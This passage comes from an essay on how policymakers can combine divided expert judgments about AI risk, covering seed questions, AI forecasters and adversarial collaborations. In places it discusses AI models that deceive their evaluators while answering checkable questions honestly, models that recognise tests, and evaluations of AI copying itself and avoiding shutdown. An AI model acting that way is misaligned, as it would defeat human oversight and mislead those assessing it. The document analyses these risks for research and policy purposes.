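| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The groups started almost level and ended 34 points apart. The more worried group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The less worried group replied that each puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, whereas writing real malware involves solving many connected ones.

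The panel was small. Of the 20 specialists invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers then dropped two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Members of a group also influenced one another. On the fourth puzzle, the estimates of three people in the more worried group went from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%, so their final answers aren't three independent opinions.

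The five remaining estimates for the hardest puzzle average 58%. If performance weighting had given one person all the weight, the result could have been anywhere from 38% to 75%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) was more thorough. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They considered ransomware attacks on small businesses and estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each would make, the chance that each step would succeed and the damage. Each expert faced up to 50 questions and gave a best guess, a range and a level of confidence for each. Superforecasters led the discussion between two rounds of estimates.

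The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of money than about probabilities. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the estimate for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. This check shows whether experts allow for their colleagues' disagreement, but the researchers acknowledge that the whole group could still be wrong. They could have used seed questions to compare the experts with the facts, but adding 15 would have increased the work by roughly a third. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

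Estimates of this kind may soon affect policy anyway. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common limits on how much expected harm a model may add before its developer must strengthen safeguards. They assumed their figures for cyberattacks and would like to replace them with estimates from the IDEA protocol and better data. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to propose any number.

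### Doubts among risk modellers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how to improve such estimates. Participants thought that a useful estimate requires knowledge of both AI and the field where it might do harm, and few people have both. Superforecasters might fill some of the gaps, but nobody knows how well they would judge, say, how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

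Experts also struggle to give informed estimates when they have no earlier data to calibrate on, as with catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues think researchers rely on expert judgment partly because tests of AI models don't measure real-world risk. If they are right, better experts can only partly solve the problem, and some of the money for expert panels would do more good if spent on better tests.

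### When a good score carries over

Performance weights help only if success on the seed questions carries over to the target question. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. The seed questions resemble the target question.
2. Both kinds of question require the same skill.
3. The experts answer both sincerely.
4. Experts who score well on the seed questions therefore deserve more weight on the target question.

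The skills may be related without being identical. Suppose half of the variation in seed scores comes from skill and half from luck, and ρ is the correlation between skill on the seed questions and skill on the target. If both are normally distributed, the chance that the higher scorer of two advisers is also the better judge of the target is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ × √0.5) / π

This comes to 69% if ρ is 0.8, 62% if it is 0.5 and 55% if it is 0.2, so when the relationship is weak, choosing the higher scorer is only slightly better than choosing at random.

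**Success of a misuse attack.** The argument mostly works for common crimes. Analysts can write seed questions about ransomware figures due for publication, or about trials that compare people's attacks on a practice network with and without AI. But they have to choose the questions carefully. The two groups in March disagreed about whether success on puzzles carries over to real attacks, so seed questions about puzzle scores would have tested a skill that was not in dispute.

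Good data is also scarce because attackers publish little and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Nobody can run a realistic trial with the most capable government hackers, so the argument is weaker for the rarest and most damaging attacks. Security companies gain when the risk looks high and AI developers gain when it looks low, which could make either insincere, but later crime figures provide some check on both.

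**Results of a safety evaluation.** The argument for performance weights is strongest here. If experts are predicting how often a company's next model will deceive users in a fixed test, earlier models have already taken that test, and the result arrives within weeks. The main danger to sincerity is that an expert who works for the developer may already know the result or be able to influence it. A new model may also recognise that it is being tested, which would make earlier results a poor guide. Even an expert who predicts the result perfectly may be wrong about what a good result means for safety.

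**Safety of a far more capable system.** All three premises are doubtful when the minister asks whether a method will keep a far more capable system safe. No seed question closely resembles this one, because nobody has built the system. Answering it may also take a different skill, because the adviser has to reason far beyond any case with a known result.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) illustrate the second problem in *Scalable Delphi*. They had AI models play panels of five experts and tested them on questions with known answers, such as how often a particular AI agent succeeds at hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did about equally well, and their estimates correlated with the true answers at between 0.91 and 0.98. On one of the three sets of tasks, the largest errors came when the agent was stronger than every agent the panel had seen.

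The two models then answered the questions from the SaferAI studies. For AI only slightly better than what attackers already had, their answers mostly agreed with the human experts' answers and with each other. For much more capable AI, Opus predicted a larger increase in the number of attackers and attacks than GPT did. Their scores were almost the same, so an analyst could not have used them to choose between the two models.

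Honest estimates are also harder to get. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on questions that will be scored, and the question of whether a safety method will fail may never be scored. If an adviser with 70% of the weight believes the method has a 30% chance of failing, and the rest of the panel says 20%, the honest combined estimate is 27%. The adviser could raise it to 69% by saying 90%, or lower it to about 7% by saying 1%. Advisers who make exclusive claims care strongly about what the minister decides, so those on every side have a motive to misreport their estimates.

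The minister's staff can at least measure how quickly the advisers' skill declines as they predict results for larger models. They could show the advisers safety results for small models and ask them to predict the results for models 10 and 100 times larger. If the same advisers predict best at both sizes, their advantage may extend to somewhat larger models. If the ranking at 100 times looks random, the staff have no reason to weight one adviser's opinion above another's for even larger models.

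### Six seed questions for the advisers

A real panel needs at least 15 seed questions, but six are enough to illustrate the kind it might use. The advisers give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question, and outside experimenters then find the true number.

1. Developers train a model to stop committing a fault that testers have found. Outsiders then write 300 new prompts intended to bring the fault back. How many will work?
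2. Testers remove every clue that a conversation is a test. By how many percentage points will the model's rate of misbehaviour rise or fall?
3. A model trained only to answer questions screens 1,000 actions proposed by an AI agent, 100 of which reviewers have marked as harmful. How many of the 100 will it block if it may block no more than 20 of the others?
4. Engineers connect that model to software that lets it act, and give it 200 long tasks. In how many will it do something its instructions forbid?
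5. A company gives a model to 1,000 users for a month and then to 100,000 for another month. How many kinds of serious fault will appear only in the second month?
6. Sixty computing students have eight hours to break into a practice network, and half of them have an AI model to help. How many more students will succeed with the model than without it?

A good seed question requires the kind of judgment that the experts disagree about. The first two questions concern C's suspicion that repairs and good test results don't last. The third and fourth concern A's hopes for systems without goals, and the fifth concerns B's belief that releasing a model in steps reveals its faults in time. The sixth is about misuse, on which the three advisers may have no fixed position.

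The questions have to be worded exactly, because different assumptions about the details can look like differences in judgment. In March, participants asked how well defended the company was and whether the AI could solve a puzzle every time or only once. For the questions above, the staff would have to define "serious fault" and "misbehaviour" with examples, and have two people who have not seen the predictions count the cases.

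The set of questions as a whole should not favor any of the advisers' schools of thought. As in the test on experiments, each camp can propose the same number of questions, and the staff can compare the advisers' scores with the scores from always giving the pessimistic answer and from always giving the optimistic one. If either approach scores as well as the best adviser, the scores are measuring outlook and the staff should not use them as weights.

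Advisers should not be able to look up, copy or influence the answers. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found this problem in ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting skill that gives entrants the current market price on some questions. By August, 442 entrants had done worse than the price they were given and none had clearly beaten it, so someone who copied the price would have outscored most of them. The minister's questions should therefore concern unpublished experiments that nobody is betting on, and B should not answer the fifth question, which is about B's employer.

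An adviser could also ask an AI model for the answers. The staff can prevent this by supervising the session. If they allow AI help, they should also test the model by itself, or they may reward an adviser for the model's skill.

### When accurate experts disagree

Even good seed questions cannot settle a dispute if accurate and inaccurate experts hold the same spread of views. Suppose eight experts estimate the chance that a safety method will fail. Four did well on the seed questions and four did badly, and the estimates in each group are 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. With equal weights, the average is 21.5%. If the four accurate experts share all the weight equally, the average is still 21.5%, and they disagree as widely as the full panel.

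For any panel whose weights add up to 1,

weighted average − equal average = n × Cov(w, x)

where n is the number of experts, w is an expert's weight, x is the same expert's estimate and Cov is the covariance between the two. If weight and estimate are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the weights change nothing. The 2022 tournament on catastrophic risk found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so a minister with a large panel should not expect weights to move the average much.

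In a small panel, luck can change the combined estimate a lot, because Cooke's method often gives one expert all the weight. In the example, the estimate would then be 1%, 5%, 20% or 60%, depending on which of the four accurate experts happened to score highest. The minister would receive a definite answer, but asking the experts another dozen seed questions might change it.

The staff can check whether weights would be useful before calculating them, by plotting each expert's seed score against his or her estimate for the target question. Weights are useful if the accurate experts cluster around one estimate, such as 20%, while the others are scattered. If the estimates are equally scattered at every level of accuracy, the staff should show the minister the whole spread.

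### AI systems as panel members

AI models could answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon, and they know something about almost every field. On ordinary forecasting questions, the best models are now about as good as the best people. Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. They had won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places in the latest contest.

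The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment is a superforecasting firm and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Metaculus avoids the problem because its professionals forecast the same new questions as the bots. In another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots.

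Metaculus's results also show that selecting forecasters by performance works when the seed and target questions are similar. Metaculus picks its bot team by the bots' scores on questions that the professionals don't answer. In the summer, the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12 points per question.

It is less clear how AI forecasters perform on unusual questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports two AI forecasts of the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside the systems' reliable range, and admitted that this was "a bad look". The author may well be right, but anyone can dismiss an unwelcome forecast this way.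 A minister should therefore decide which questions to trust an AI forecaster on before seeing its forecasts.

Simulated experts have already replaced human ones in some risk estimates. SaferAI had the resources for a human panel on only one of the nine kinds of attack in its December study. For the others, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert reviewed the results. On the attack that both panels judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and in some cases the human panel's estimate of total risk was more than ten times as high as the simulated panel's.

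Five characters played by one model are also much less independent than five people. Lorenz and Fritz found that different characters on the same AI model gave first estimates 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same character on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the characters read a summary of one another's views, the gap between characters on the same model shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4 points. An analyst should therefore count all the characters on one model as roughly one expert, and use models from several companies. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

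Simulated panels are useful for finding badly worded questions before busy people have to answer them. One question in the December study was about ransom payments. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the amount they pay if they do, $550,000. Four out of five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two figures, although the question was only about the amount. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human ones.

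### Asking AI about AI safety

Using AI to judge whether AI is safe creates a further problem, which Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. The system giving the estimate is the same kind as the one being assessed, and it may have the faults the panel is trying to detect.

Suppose the minister asks a model whether the method used to train it is safe. An honest model answers yes with probability 0.8 if the method works and 0.3 if it does not, so a yes favours the method by a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. But if the method fails, the model may have learned to deceive people, in which case it would always answer yes. If half of the failures produce a deceptive model, the probability of a yes when the method fails rises to 0.65. The likelihood ratio then falls to 0.8/0.65, or about 1.2, so the model's answer is very weak evidence that the method works.

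Good seed scores do not solve this problem, because a deceptive model could answer every checkable question accurately and mislead the minister only about the target question. C thinks such deception is likely in very capable systems, while B thinks testing would reveal it. A minister who relied on the model's answer to choose between them would be assuming that B is right, at least about that model.

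Policymakers also have less dramatic reasons to be cautious about AI models' judgments on safety. Models learn from human writing, and some schools of thought account for far more of the writing on AI safety than others. Developers also influence their models' answers about safety, and they profit if those answers reassure governments.

AI can still contribute in ways that people can check. The staff can calculate the panel's estimate for the target with and without the AI members. They can also ask a model to look for mistakes in each adviser's reasoning. If the model flags a step in A's argument as false, the minister doesn't have to trust it, because B and C can examine the step themselves and A can try to defend it.

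## Adversarial collaboration between experts who disagree

When accurate experts disagree as widely as inaccurate ones, the minister can't settle the dispute by weighting their estimates. The minister could instead pay them to investigate it together. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree first settle what evidence would count for each side, then carry out a joint study. B and C, for example, might spend three months designing an experiment that both consider fair, then sign the same report whatever the result.

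Adversarial collaboration uses each adviser's expertise to check the others. A minister can't tell whether one adviser has chosen an easy test, but an adviser who disagrees can, and has a strong reason to object.

### Debates, panels and the science court

In a public debate, each expert tries to win over an audience, and nobody collects new evidence. Red-teaming produces evidence, because outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. But the attackers don't have to hold a rival theory, and if they fail, a critic can say they weren't skilled enough. A consensus panel looks for a statement all its members can sign. They can often reach one by making the wording vaguer, which hides the disagreement policymakers need to understand.

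In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal institution, later known as the science court. In the version a US presidential task force worked out in 1976, advocates for each side would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. These judges would rule on the facts and leave policy to politicians. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, and the federal government never set up a permanent court.

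A science court would give the minister a ruling by a fixed date, which an adversarial collaboration can't promise. But somebody would have to choose the judges, and judges from neighbouring fields would also have trouble telling which experts to trust, though less than the minister does. They would also rule on existing evidence, which has not been enough for A, B and C to agree.

### Kahneman's rules and Tetlock's bets

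Daniel Kahneman, who had worked with Gary Klein on when to trust intuition, gave the method its name. In 2001 he published a set of rules for it with the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig. The main steps are:

1. The two sides identify what they disagree about and, if the dispute is deep, choose an arbiter whom both trust.
2. They design a first experiment together. Each side says which results would change its mind at least a little, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
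3. Each side may propose another experiment after seeing the first results, since that is when people think of objections.
4. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other withdraws.
5. Everyone signs a joint article. If the two sides still disagree, each adds its own discussion, at a length fixed in advance.

Kahneman and Hertwig tried the rules on their own dispute, with Mellers as arbiter. Many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig thought the mistake would largely disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, and Kahneman thought it would often remain. They still disagreed after the experiments and wrote separate discussions.

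Identifying the kind of disagreement comes first and can be the hardest step, because the experts may not know what kind they have. The working paper *Why They Disagree* breaks a popular podcast's arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An experiment can test a factual or causal premise, but it can't determine how much risk a country should accept, so an arbiter should set that question aside at the start.

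Philip Tetlock, who studied how experts explain away their failed forecasts, puts more emphasis on making people keep their word. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on negotiated bets about the issues that divide them. Each school would state in advance how far a given result should shift its beliefs, and public scorecards would give it a reason to honour the bet. The scorecards are named after the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished research programmes that successfully predict new facts from those that only adjust their theories after failures.

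### Rival theories of consciousness

One of the largest adversarial collaborations so far tested two theories of what makes an experience conscious. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends mainly on a closely connected network towards the back of the brain, which stays active as long as the experience lasts. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a burst of activity that involves the front of the brain.

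Leading supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and registered opposing predictions. Laboratories that favoured neither theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The group, the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in Nature in 2025. Supporters of the first theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Supporters of the second had predicted another burst of activity when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Both sides also made some correct predictions.

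Neither side gave up its theory, and both wrote responses arguing that the failures were not fatal. But outsiders now have a record of each theory failing a test that its own supporters had agreed was fair, so those supporters can't easily say that a hostile laboratory misunderstood them.

A second collaboration on consciousness, called INTREPID, ran into a different difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that when theories are about different things, an experiment for which they can all make predictions may test only a side issue. Some theorists must add assumptions to make any prediction, so they have little confidence in it and lose little if it fails. The minister's advisers could easily end up with such a test, because A's theory is about goals, B's is about a process of testing and repair, and C's is about systems that don't exist yet. The arbiter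 should therefore ask each adviser how confident they are in a prediction and how much they would change their mind if it failed.

### What participants say afterwards

Losing sides rarely concede in other fields either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About a third said people had changed their minds, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. No scholar said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had moved too little. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

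The scholars were more positive about the work itself. Most thought it was better than their other research, nobody thought it was worse, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances. These opinions probably overstate the method's merits, because all 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Tetlock and Clark are also prominent advocates of adversarial collaboration.

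Arbiters could see which choices each team would have made on its own, and how those choices would have led to confident, contradictory results. This should make a minister cautious about any safety study that one camp designed alone, even a careful one.

Sometimes the two sides find out why their results differ. In the 1980s Miriam Erez had found that people perform better when they help set their own goals, while Gary Latham had found that it made no difference. With a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, they designed experiments together and traced much of the conflict to a difference in instructions that their published conclusions didn't show. Erez's experimenters had curtly told people their goal, while Latham's had given them a reason for it.

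### Eleven concerned and eleven sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI risk in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research and paid for the study, recommended many of them.

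Readers of the tournament report had suspected that the superforecasters never properly understood the case for worry. This time the sceptics read a long series of essays making that case and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

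The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
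| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| A severe bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| The same, from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The same, at any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Discussion probably doesn't explain the fall from 25% to 20%. The individual forecasts show that the same person had the middle estimate in the concerned group before and after. This person lowered it because leaders and the public had reacted to AI risk more seriously than expected that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six gave reasons of this kind. Among the sceptics, about as many moved down as up.

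The lower half of the table uses a wider definition of a bad outcome, which includes AI halving the world's population or making people's lives miserable, as well as extinction. On this measure, the two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were close, and they disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

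These answers show that the two groups disagree less about what matters to a minister than their headline estimates suggest. The concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe this century, but less than five times theirs for severe bad outcomes over the same period. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

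### Why eight weeks changed so little

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. But Rosenberg and colleagues can't rule out misunderstanding, because some participants still felt misunderstood and a person can summarise an argument without understanding why others find it convincing.

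The sceptics and the concerned participants also differed more fundamentally in how they reasoned. Sceptics pointed out that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants pointed out that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The same arithmetic supports either conclusion. Five independent steps with a 50% chance each will all happen about 3% of the time. If disaster requires all five steps, the risk is about 3%, but if survival requires all five, the risk is about 97%. The groups disagreed about which outcome to expect by default, and neither could settle that by estimating the steps more carefully.

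The sceptics also gave less weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about whether this difference counts against the concerned group. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory. Another replied that an argument is probably bad if it doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records, and that the superforecasters had less to lose by changing their minds.

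The reply has some merit, but those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years. Although Tetlock and colleagues found that experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of political question, nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology 75 years ahead.

The two groups also trusted different people. For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants said they would become much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the same question said it would make no difference to them.

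Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

### Measuring the value of a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's view on the main dispute. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, they gave the probability that the event in question would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues used these forecasts to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

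In one of their examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it does not, her estimate must fall to 15.7% ((20% − 0.35 × 28%)/0.65), because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one.

The value of information is the amount Alice expects to learn about the main question from the crux:

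value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

C is the event in the crux and U is the catastrophe. D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q, and equals p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't, so the crux's value is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217. The crux is therefore worth about 2% as much to Alice as certainty, even though it would move her estimate by 8 percentage points in one direction or 4 in the other.

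Alice's 2% is typical of the concerned group's better questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each person, the median was 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics. Some popular topics had no value for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before release.

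Resolving a crux can inform both sides without bringing them closer together. Two people can expect the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates only if they disagree about what the answer will be. If they assigned the same probabilities to the possible answers, each person's later estimates would average out to their current one, so the expected gap could not shrink. The best crux is therefore an event that both sides would interpret in the same way but only one side expects.

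Suppose B and C argue about whether stepwise deployment will end in disaster. They agree to have outsiders use new tools to check a retired model for a harmful goal that the company's tests missed before release.

| | Chance that outsiders find one | Estimated risk now | Risk if they find one | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 10% | 40% | 6.7% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
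| Gap between B and C | | 70 points | 50 points | 58 points |

In this invented case, B's and C's views would end up closer whatever the outsiders find. The two would still disagree widely, but the minister would have learned which of them better understood what the tests could miss.

### The leading crux

The study's best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI could make workable plans for copying itself, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown in the wild. This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The next best question came top for only seven pairs.

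Even so, resolving the crux would not bring the experts much closer. In one typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael, Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If an evaluator found the three abilities by the deadline, Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If nobody found them, the gap would shrink to about 19. Weighting these results by a probability between their two forecasts for the crux gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, only one point less than before.

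The median sceptic would have moved more than Blake, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the crux only a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the case in which the crux does not occur and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. This makes the crux slow to help a policymaker, because nobody can confirm that the abilities are absent until 2031, although an evaluator could report them at any time before then.

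Evaluators did not report all three abilities in their main assessments of 2025. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found that models could do many of the component tasks, such as renting computers from cloud companies, but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. In August, METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to establish itself outside human control. Much stronger models have since replaced those systems, so these findings are a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026. A minister would have to ask evaluators for a finding on the newest models.

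The minister should also ask what the experts mean by avoiding shutdown. The phrase might cover an AI that keeps spare copies on rented servers, or one that hides inside a secure data centre, which is far harder. A sceptic might imagine the first and a concerned participant the second, and each could then take the result as confirming what they already believed.

Because the participants used aliases, outsiders can't check whether any of them have changed their minds since 2023. Two of the five named alignment researchers, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, have recently given stark warnings about AI, so for three of the five to halve their estimates by 2030, the other three would probably all have to do so. If fewer than three do, the concerned group's answers imply that its median estimate will rise to about 32%, while the median sceptic's estimate will stay the same.

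### A crux that came true early

Another question was whether AI would solve a famous open problem by 2030, such as one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. AI has since settled one Millennium problem and helped to settle another, so the answer is almost certainly yes, although a panel makes the decision under the question's rules.

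Both groups' answers in 2023 suggest that this should barely change their views, so it does little to settle the dispute. The concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. The result also favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. This is weak evidence, because participants spent about ten minutes on the question, but it is another reason not to assume that the people who fear AI most are also the best at predicting its progress.

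Experts may not react as they said they would. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their risk estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because politicians were paying attention. When asked how likely a catastrophe would be after two increasingly deadly AI disasters, concerned participants gave a median answer of 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. The second figure is lower than the group's estimate without any disasters. A minister should ask advisers such questions twice and give them time to think.

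### What rivals can agree on

Experts who disagree can also work together without running a test. In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and remain under human control. *AI 2027*, published the same month, describes a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, to set out what they agreed on in the magazine Asterisk.

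They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a much more general and capable kind, which would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that AI should not make important decisions alone or control critical systems. They supported more transparency from AI companies and more expertise in government, and agreed that government should watch for any company secretly using AI to speed up its own research.

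The statement is useful to a minister because its authors disagree sharply about how soon such systems will arrive. It doesn't show whose forecast is better, since nobody had to make a prediction to sign it. It also doesn't help much with exclusive claims, since the alignment problem could be unsolved whether A, B or C is right.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models and published the results. A rival has a good reason to look hard for faults, so their findings are better evidence than a company's report on itself. But the two companies had not made opposing predictions about a shared experiment, and the results could not show which of them had the better approach to safety.

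### Setting up a collaboration for the minister

The minister's staff could begin by asking each adviser to fill in a row for every proposed crux, like the rows for B and C above. The staff don't need to understand AI to check the arithmetic. If C puts the present risk at 80% but gives 90% if the test goes one way and 85% if it goes the other, C has made a mistake, because the present estimate has to lie between the other two. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, for errors of this kind.

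The rows would also expose unstated assumptions. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the 2023 study, says that people in policy debates rely on forecasts all the time but rarely state the belief they start from. An adviser who has to write down a number must tell the minister how likely a theory had made a result, not only that the result was "consistent with" the theory.

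The advisers may be the wrong people to carry out the study, because they have publicly claimed that only their own methods work and a bad result could damage their reputations. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main advocates refuse, and several of their scholars recommended including junior researchers, who have less at stake. The minister could ask A, B and C each to nominate a younger colleague, then have the three advisers approve the design before the experiment starts.

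Participants in adversarial collaborations told Isch and colleagues that agreeing on methods took longer than in ordinary projects, and busy people often need an arbiter to keep them going. AI may be able to help. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to organise the evidence, structure the debate and suggest experiments in a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display (*AI Assists Adversarial Collaboration in Debate on Minority Salience*). In disputes about AI safety, the advisers should check such suggestions for bias, since the tests a model suggests could favour systems like it.

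A small group can also give a misleading picture of a whole field. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their 11 sceptics to see how much the results depended on chance, the ranking of many cruxes changed. The organisers had also chosen people who could discuss the subject politely, so experts who refuse to talk to the other side were probably missing. A minister can use such a group to find good questions, but should not treat its median as the opinion of all sceptics or all safety researchers.

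Some disagreements will remain after any experiment the advisers can run in time. C may go through 30 proposed cruxes and give the same estimate of the risk whichever way each one turns out. C could still be right, but the minister would know, before paying for any experiment, that no result on the list would bring C to agree with the others, and that waiting for all three advisers to agree would amount to choosing C's policy.

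## Decisions when no expert can be singled out

A minister who can't wait for advisers to agree has to act without knowing which of them is right. This matters less if one of the available policies would do well whichever adviser is right.

### When it matters who is right

Suppose, for simplicity, that A's and B's methods can't both work. After testing the advisers, the minister gives a 40% chance that A's works, 30% that B's does and 30% that neither does. If a safe system is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, each choice is worth its probability of success, minus any extra cost.

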